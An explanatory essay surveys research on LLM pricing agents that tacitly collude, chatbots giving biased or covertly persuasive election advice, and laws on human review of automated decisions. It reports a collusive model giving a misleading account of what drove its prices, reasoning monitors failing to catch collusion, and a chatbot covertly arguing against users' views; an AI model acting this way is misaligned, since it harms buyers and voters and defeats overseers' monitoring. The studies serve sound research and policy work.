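LLMs don't need the long training that made Q-learning look impractical. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each copy received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the rival was also an AI.

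Prices rose well above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions. One version included repeated reminders not to undermine profitability, while the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, the models given the first version answered that lower prices sell more, even though their instructions did not include that note.

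Because an AI experiment can restart from any point, Fish and colleagues could test whether the notes influenced the prices. They reran early periods with the model's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars, and prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The fear of a price war therefore explains some of the effect, but probably not much.

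In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, which works out to an index of 0.43. GPT-5.2 still colluded, though less profitably than GPT-4. The question is becoming practical because Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have all adopted generative AI for pricing.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing products between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two LLM-run firms each decided how much of two products to make. Each firm came to concentrate on one product and leave the other to its rival, again without communicating directly.

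### Mixing models and changing the set-up

If copies of one model avoid undercutting each other, requiring sellers to use different vendors might restore competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four sellers, using cheap models from four developers. The models set prices for 200 periods with their reasoning switched off or turned down as far as possible. When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT gained nothing because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

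Mixing the models did not reliably help buyers. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest price, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded successfully. The others priced a few cents below it, and it responded to only about one in five new price cuts. A court that assumed the culprit was the seller that gained most would have picked the wrong one.

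In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The competitive profit was 0.08. With these profits, tacit collusion requires a discount factor of at least about 0.54, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of identical goods. The requirement is lower because customers who prefer a particular product do not all switch at once when a rival cuts its price.

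The way a firm connects a model to the market may matter as much as the choice of model, so an inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss why prices are high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher test, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs ended up pricing near cost. LLMs that set one price per period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. LLMs that saw only a summary of their own results and issued a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive level. When the two kinds of LLM competed, the first sometimes set a high price and the second undercut it just enough to take the customers, with both staying above cost.

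### Conditions that break collusion

The most encouraging evidence comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study ran sellers on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and tested one difference at a time. A seller's instructions set how far ahead it should count profits, which made it patient or short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
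| --- | --- |
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM | 10% |
| One LLM with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient LLM and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Four patient LLMs | 11% |
| Five patient LLMs | 3% |

The theory predicts the effect of patience, because each seller must be patient enough on its own to keep its price high. If two sellers of identical goods have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the second will undercut the first, and the first gains nothing by holding its price. Information matters because a seller that cannot see a rival's price cannot tell whether its own sales fell because the rival cut its price or because demand was weak.

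Real firms differ in all these ways, so laboratory results from identical agents probably exaggerate the danger. But the results in the table follow no simple rule. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, and a difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee's four Claude sellers captured most of the monopoly gain, whereas four DeepSeek-R1 sellers raised prices modestly. How many sellers are needed to protect buyers evidently depends on the model.

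Telling AI sellers to favor immediate profit does not always lower prices. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit now is always better than profit later, but the average price stayed at about 1.69, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often. They did not say how much better, so a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 could have followed the instruction and still colluded.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

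Some economists suspect that many of these high prices are accidents. A program that stops experimenting too early may never learn that a lower price would earn more. Two such programs can get stuck at a high price without either punishing the other for cutting its price. In an older study that Calvano and colleagues discuss, programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish a rival, restricted output even more than programs with memory.

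In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) worked out when sellers that estimate demand from past sales end up charging collusive prices. Some of these sellers ignore their rivals' prices. If all of them do and they experiment too little, prices can settle almost anywhere, including close to the monopoly level. If they keep experimenting, prices fall to the competitive level. Sellers that track their rivals' prices earn more than those that don't, so each has a reason to start tracking, and the market becomes competitive once all of them do.

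High prices would last longer if sellers punish price cuts, because a smarter competitor could not profit by undercutting them, whereas it could exploit sellers whose prices are high by accident. Wu and Zeevi's result covers only accidental high prices, because their sellers always try to maximize revenue in the next period and so have no reason to sacrifice profit to punish anyone. The evidence that high prices would last is stronger for the Q-learning programs. In about half of the sessions in the main example, neither program could have done better against the other's strategy, and in the rest the average loss from not using the best strategy was tiny. The evidence is weaker for LLMs. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed its rival's price changes only slightly, and nobody has shown that its strategy was the best available.

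### Reading the model's reasoning

An LLM that sets prices writes down its reasons, which a human cartel would avoid doing. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether an inspector could use those reasons to detect collusion. They ran nine LLMs in markets with two and three sellers. They extracted the factors cited in each model's written reasoning and estimated from the price record which factors actually influenced its prices. They also compared the attitude expressed in the reasoning, competitive or cooperative, with the attitude shown by the prices.

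Models that described their reasoning honestly did not necessarily set competitive prices. The most collusive model admitted its cooperative intentions but gave a misleading account of what drove its prices. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which rivals it was responding to, but still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring models' reasoning cannot be a safeguard by itself.

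A search for suspicious phrases would do no better. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans that Fish and colleagues collected mentioned a price war. Even an explicit sentence such as "a price cut would start a price war" states something that any human manager may lawfully think.

### Trading programs and what share prices reveal

In financial markets, competition also makes private information public. Suppose some traders discover that the AI company in the earlier example lied about its safety tests, and that its shares are worth $90 instead of $100. Each wants to sell before the others do. Their selling pushes the price down, which warns investors and may prompt the auditor to look again. If the traders hold back to protect their profits, the warning is weaker.

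A standard model of informed trading, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, shows how much less the price adjusts when informed traders act together instead of competing. When n informed traders compete in a single round of trading, the price closes on average n/(n + 1) of the gap between the old price and the true value. Suppose shares trade at $100 but are worth $90. If four traders compete, the price falls to about $92 on average. If the four act as one, the price closes only half of the gap and falls to about $95.

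Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders in a model of this type with reinforcement-learning programs. Without any agreement or communication, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identify two causes, punishment (as with the pricing programs) and a bias in learning. A program that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck may stop trying such trades. If all the programs learn in the same way, they share this bias and none of them competes the profit away, which harms the market as much as a shared motive would.

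The evidence comes from simulations of a simple market, and one trader with a different design might break the pattern. But the objection about slow learning is weaker for financial markets because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, millions of interactions can take place in them within days or even hours.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty has a similar focus. Courts therefore look for an agreement between sellers rather than for high prices. Two gas stations that keep their prices up by watching each other's signs, without agreeing to, have usually broken no law. This is reasonable because high prices can have innocent causes, and a judge can hardly order a station to ignore the sign across the road. Regulators also assumed that such tacit collusion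 was too difficult for people to be a common problem.

If software makes it easy to collude without communicating, much of the harm falls outside the law. Existing law is easier to apply when AI sellers do communicate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the testing company Andon Labs in which LLMs that could communicate with each other used that ability to collude. Enforcers have also warned firms not to blame their software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That warning doesn't settle what a firm has done wrong if its model only watched public prices.

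The RealPage case was closer to a traditional cartel. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and tenants and the Justice Department alleged that it based these recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors deal only with a common intermediary. In the settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using rivals' current confidential data to recommend rents, to train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Keppo and colleagues' finding about unequal data gives some support to restricting data in this way. But the settlement binds only RealPage, and it does not stop landlords from using separate AI systems that read publicly advertised rents.

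California went further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. The law prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts tending to rule out independent action. If two shops rent the same LLM to set prices and feed it each other's public prices, their method might well fall within the definition, but they would not be liable without a conspiracy or coercion. The law therefore makes hidden agreements easier to pursue but does not ban tacit collusion.

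### Remedies tried in simulated markets

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude, but the results are poor. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave pairs of LLM-run firms a written prohibition on collusion and found no reliable improvement. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left them above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A warning may therefore be worth including, but a regulator could not rely on it.

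Penalties reduced collusion more effectively. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added an outside program that compared market results with a public rulebook, opened a case when the firms seemed to be dividing the market, and imposed the listed sanctions. Severe collusion fell from 50% of 90 runs to 5.6%. The program's findings were based on the firms' market behavior, so they did not depend on the models explaining themselves honestly.

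Garra charged the sellers expected damages that grew with the overcharge, which brought prices close to the competitive level. In practice, the deterrent depends on the chance of having to pay. If damages are three times the overcharge, a seller can expect to lose money by overcharging only if that chance is above one third. Under current law, that chance is close to zero for tacit collusion, so this remedy would need new legislation. A court would also have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate.

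Adding a third seller that behaved randomly had the strongest effect in Garra's experiments, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. However, someone would have to finance such a seller. Garra's original sellers were also not very collusive, since prices exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5% of runs under the more collusive instructions.

Regulators could also test pricing systems before sellers use them. Clark and Ershov suggest simulating a rival's price cut and flagging any system that retaliates to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues would let courts demand the program and run it in a simulation of the market under investigation, which nobody can do with a human manager. For LLMs, the simulation would have to include the seller's exact instructions, the price history it gives the model and the models its rivals use, since changing any of these has changed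 the result in experiments.

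## Elections in which voters take advice from AI

Citizens who think their government has behaved badly usually have to wait for an election, whereas a customer who finds a price too high can buy elsewhere the same day. For the election to work as a check, voters must find out what the government did, judge it, and vote it out if enough of them disapprove. Suppose a government left the AI company in the earlier example unregulated, and the company then lied about its failed safety test. The government loses votes over this only if some of its supporters hear about the failure, blame the government and care enough to switch.

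A chatbot can find news for voters, summarise it or recommend a party. The recommendation is the easiest to resist, because voters can see it and disagree. Voters who rely on a summary that omits a scandal can't consider that scandal when deciding how to vote.

Voters have always taken biased advice from parties, newspapers and friends, but the effects of rival campaigns partly cancel out. If two parties each win over 1 in 100 voters from the other, the result stays about the same, and each party has a reason to expose the other's lies. When a chatbot leans towards one party, there is no rival in the conversation to challenge it, and its effects on millions of users all favour that party.

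### How many voters ask

Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for election information depend heavily on the question asked. In an October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 election (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of those users, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In a May poll described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Another survey put past use at 40% of adults, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

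Many people also read AI-written accounts of politics without opening a chatbot. In a 2025 Pew survey, 65% of Americans said they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results.

Usage records suggest that people rarely ask AI for voting advice. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 1 in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic. The figures are compatible with the surveys, which count someone as a user even if they asked about an election only once among hundreds of other conversations.

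### What the chatbots recommend

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides, which match users' opinions to party programmes by a published method. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The Christian Democrats almost never came first, even when the user's views matched theirs exactly. They won 18 of the 150 seats a week after the warning.

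The problem recurred in local elections. In March 2026 the authority warned that chatbots were ignoring local parties, NL Times reported. Dutch media had also found AI-generated voting guides that listed nonexistent parties. The creator of the most criticised guide took it offline. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) had no means to ban or regulate such guides, according to its memo *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

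In Japan's February 2026 election, five models from three companies recommended the Communist Party for most voter profiles with left-leaning views. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) attributes this to the sources the models could access. A cautious voter who asked a second company's chatbot would probably have got the same answer and trusted it more.

Errors can also favour whoever is in power. *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* (Rónay, 2026) describes a Hungarian test in which ChatGPT and Gemini easily recognised profiles that fitted Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz. They often directed people whose views were closer to its main rival, Tisza, to smaller parties, including some that were no longer running a national list. Advice like that splits the opposition's votes without persuading anyone to support the government.

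A German test was more favourable. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election, and asked it which party each should support. The voters had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes, immigration and climate policy, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza scored the match between a voter and a party by adding up their disagreements:

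match = −Σ w · |x − z|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores 0. Suppose a voter is 2 points from a party on an issue of importance 5, 3 points away on one of importance 1, and in agreement on the third. The match scores −(2 × 5 + 3 × 1), or −13.

In just over half of cases, Gemini recommended a party that matched the person better than the one they had voted for. It recommended the same party in just over a third of cases and a worse match in about 12%. The average improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. However, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Atkinson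 and Saproza could not establish why Gemini's recommendations differed from the formula's in this way.

The measure also makes the chatbot look better than it is, because it treats anyone who chose a party for its honesty or competence as having chosen badly. This omission is serious when elections are meant to check power, since a governing party can share a voter's views on all three issues and still have covered up a failed safety test. Conventional voting guides that compare only policy positions have the same weakness.

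Chatbots often avoid recommending a party or candidate outright. They mostly did so before Spain's general election, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference (Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026)). The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the 2026 midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained a clear recommendation. But when ChatGPT had access to its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations.

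These slants largely cancel out in the vote count, since Democrats and Republicans each get a more favorable account of their own side. They still slightly weaken elections as a check on the government, because a government usually loses power only when some of its supporters desert it. Two AI judges rated the slant for the project, and they may have missed any bias they shared with ChatGPT.

Users who press a chatbot for a voting recommendation can often get one. Four of the five chatbots that NPR tested produced lists of candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In a separate study of seven chatbots, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of these findings.

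### Experiments on persuasion

Several large experiments have measured how far a chatbot can move opinion when it is instructed to persuade. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters who spoke to a pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

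In a companion study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and others tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The most persuasive models gave the most information and the most misinformation (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Britons rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters included four world champions and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat.

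| Persuader | Shift in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at telling which claims were false. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

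In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already about as persuasive as it is possible to be, although a charity donation does not meet their stricter test.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then studied them for eight more. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The single conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, while the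 covert campaign moved it by 1 point, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7.

### Why covert argument did so much less

This is partly because the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the experimenters added economic news and suggested topics to the app.

But rarity explains only a small part of the gap. On a combined measure of attitudes, the covert campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert effect was 0.068 among people who received the argument, still less than a fifth of the open effect. The covert arguments were short. The median covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the median open conversation.

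Timing probably matters too, because the experimenters measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas participants might have seen their last covert argument weeks earlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A company that wanted to sway an election could therefore achieve more by acting in the last few days before the vote.

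It would also risk discovery. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Voting advice resembles the open conversation in that a voter who asks a chatbot how to vote is likely to read a full answer, which gives the chatbot a chance to persuade that the covert chatbot lacked. But according to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A voter who asks for advice may expect a neutral answer, and the experiments do not establish how strongly such a voter would react to a slightly biased one.

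### When a small shift decides an election

Suppose 30% of voters take advice from chatbots, and the advice moves 1 in 100 of them from one party to its rival. Then 0.3% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by twice as much:

change in margin = 2 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.6 percentage points

If only 8% of voters take advice, the change is 0.16 points. If 3% take advice but it moves 21 in 100 of them, the change is about 1.3 points. The last case is extreme, because people's views on a candidate are usually firmer than their views on basic income.

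The formula uses the net movement. If the advice moves 6 in 1,000 users towards one party and 4 in 1,000 towards the other, the net movement is 2 in 1,000, and with 30% of voters taking advice the margin changes by only 0.12 points. A shift of 0.6 points becomes decisive when most of it goes one way, the affected voters live where the race is close, and the effect lasts until they vote. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona and Georgia by about 0.3 and 0.2 points, so a shift of that size against him would have reversed the result in both states, though he would still have won the presidency.

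A small party's seats can depend on even fewer votes. Germany's BSW missed the 5% threshold for seats in the 2025 federal election by about 9,500 votes. If it had entered parliament, the governing coalition would not have had a majority. Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW in Atkinson and Saproza's test. Chatbots that consistently leave out a small party could change who governs, though nothing suggests that they lost the BSW those 9,500 votes.

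### What the advice replaces

A chatbot's errors matter less if voters would otherwise have relied on something worse, such as a partisan leaflet or a rumour. Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. People with little time for politics can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a leaflet, and in the German test the least interested voters gained most. A ban on AI voting advice would deprive them of this help. How well AI informs people depends on the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

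The secret ballot also keeps the final decision with people. Voters can ignore the advice they get without explaining why, and no vendor can cast their votes. To change a result, a flawed chatbot therefore has to mislead many voters separately, whereas a flawed draft ruling has to get past only one judge. But secrecy does not protect the information voters rely on. If millions of them read the same misleading summary, counting more votes does not correct the error, just as adding jurors does not help when they all see the same misleading evidence.

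### Voting on AI policy

The circularity is greatest when the election is partly about AI. Voters who want to know whether the government should have regulated the company in the example may ask that company's chatbot. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI developers have shown an interest in it. A nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The researchers reason that a company is more likely to steer users on policies like this than on abortion, where it has no obvious stake. A company has an even greater stake in how its own products are regulated, and it can change its chatbot's instructions for all users at once.

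Competition between vendors would help on some questions. If a proposed rule favoured one company, its rivals' chatbots might give the arguments against it. But a rule that raised costs for every AI company, such as stricter liability for accidents, might have no vendor's support. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence over public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

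Auditors could check for this by asking each chatbot about a failed safety test and changing only the name of the company responsible. If the answer is milder for the chatbot's own developer than for a rival, the chatbot favours its maker. Including a drug company with a comparable failure could reveal leniency towards the whole AI industry. The auditors would need to use real people's accounts as well as new ones, because the Princeton results show that a chatbot's memory can change its answers. They would also need newspapers or rival candidates to publicise the results, since a voter who asked the chatbot about the audit would be relying on the system being audited.

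## Legal rights to a decision by a human

When a public office turns someone down on an AI system's advice, that person cannot ignore the advice as a voter can ignore a chatbot's, and so needs a legal right to have a human review the case. Laws differ on who can demand human involvement, for which decisions, whether it comes before or after the decision, and what the human must be able to do.

Suppose someone applies for housing benefit. The agency's AI system reads their bank statements, mistakes a one-off insurance payment for regular income, and recommends refusal. An official opens the recommendation but not the statements, and signs the refusal two minutes later.

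### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The benefit refusal clearly has a legal effect. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 list the denial of housing benefit as an example. It is harder to establish that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, because an official signed it. Under the guidelines, the signature counts as human involvement only if the official has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The official in the example had the authority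 but never opened the bank statements. This was a nominal review, in which a person signs a decision without examining it independently.

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A human therefore usually becomes involved only after the decision is made, and only if the person asks.

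A benefits agency would normally rely on a law that authorises automation, and Article 22 then leaves the safeguards to that law. German social authorities, for instance, may issue fully automated decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, but they must take account of relevant facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss, such as an explanation of the insurance payment.

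The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records. If the applicant had claimed a disability benefit, the agency could have automated the decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In either case, it would also have needed suitable safeguards.

### When a score counts as the decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having its staff sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) restricted this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

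The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm TLT points out that a poor score here led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which had not calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

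The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption covers credit scoring. The CJEU also did not define "strongly". Officials who follow 98% of an AI system's recommendations may be signing without reading, or they may be checking carefully and finding the system nearly always right. The court's test depends on how much influence the score has, so it could cover both cases.

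The benefits agency both produced the recommendation and signed the refusal, whereas SCHUFA and the bank split those tasks. The SCHUFA judgment still helps the applicant, because it shows that the court examines what determined the result even when a human formally made the decision.

### The right to an explanation

A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing how the organisation reached it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the CJEU explained what this means in a case it decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated check, had found her not creditworthy.

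The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. For example, the benefits agency could tell the applicant that the system would have recommended approval if not for the insurance payment. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

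This standard is harder to meet with an LLM than with a credit formula. An LLM can write a clear reason for a refusal, but that reason may not be what caused the refusal, as Posner argued about AI judges. The agency could test the reason by removing the insurance payment from the file and running the system again several times.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 has not changed as of December 2026, but the EU institutions are negotiating an amendment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal reworded Article 22 to state when fully automated decisions are allowed, rather than begin with a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be worded as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The difference is smaller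 than it sounds, because the proposed text allows these decisions in only three situations and so still forbids them in all others.

The proposed change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a lender that relies on this exception must show that full automation is necessary, which is difficult if its staff could decide the applications. Under the proposal, the lender could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision.

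The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the first change and kept the second. In April 2026 its presidency presented a text that preserved the prohibition, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and kept the right to human intervention, but allowed automation for contracts "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The contract change would make little difference to the benefit case, since the agency relies on legislation, not a contract.

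The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has a position too, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Disagreements within the EPP, the largest group in the Parliament, have interrupted the Parliament's work on its position, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

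### Duties of oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers and users of AI whether or not anyone complains. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. A system that only does preparatory work can be exempt from this category, but not if it profiles people. The system in the example evaluates the applicant's finances, so it would almost certainly count as high-risk.

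A developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. An official who must clear thirty files an hour arguably lacks that support. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review and does not generally require a person to re-examine each case.

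The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the right in Article 22, this one does not depend on the decision being solely automated, so it applies even when the official has signed the decision. However, it does not entitle the applicant to a new decision.

Most of these rules are not yet in force. An amendment that the Council approved in June 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Digital Policy Alert, the postponement also covers the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide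 their case. The right to an explanation is in another chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so the applicant probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since early 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Automated decisions that use sensitive data are still banned, with exceptions similar to the EU's. A British agency would therefore have much more freedom to automate decisions about housing benefit than about disability benefit.

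Under the new law, a decision is "solely" automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. This factor applies to the benefit case, because the system's assessment of the applicant's finances produced the whole result. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could tighten the test or treat a two-minute sign-off as enough.

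### Two Californian laws

California has the most specific definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulations count a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse that output together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the regulations treat the system as having replaced human judgement.

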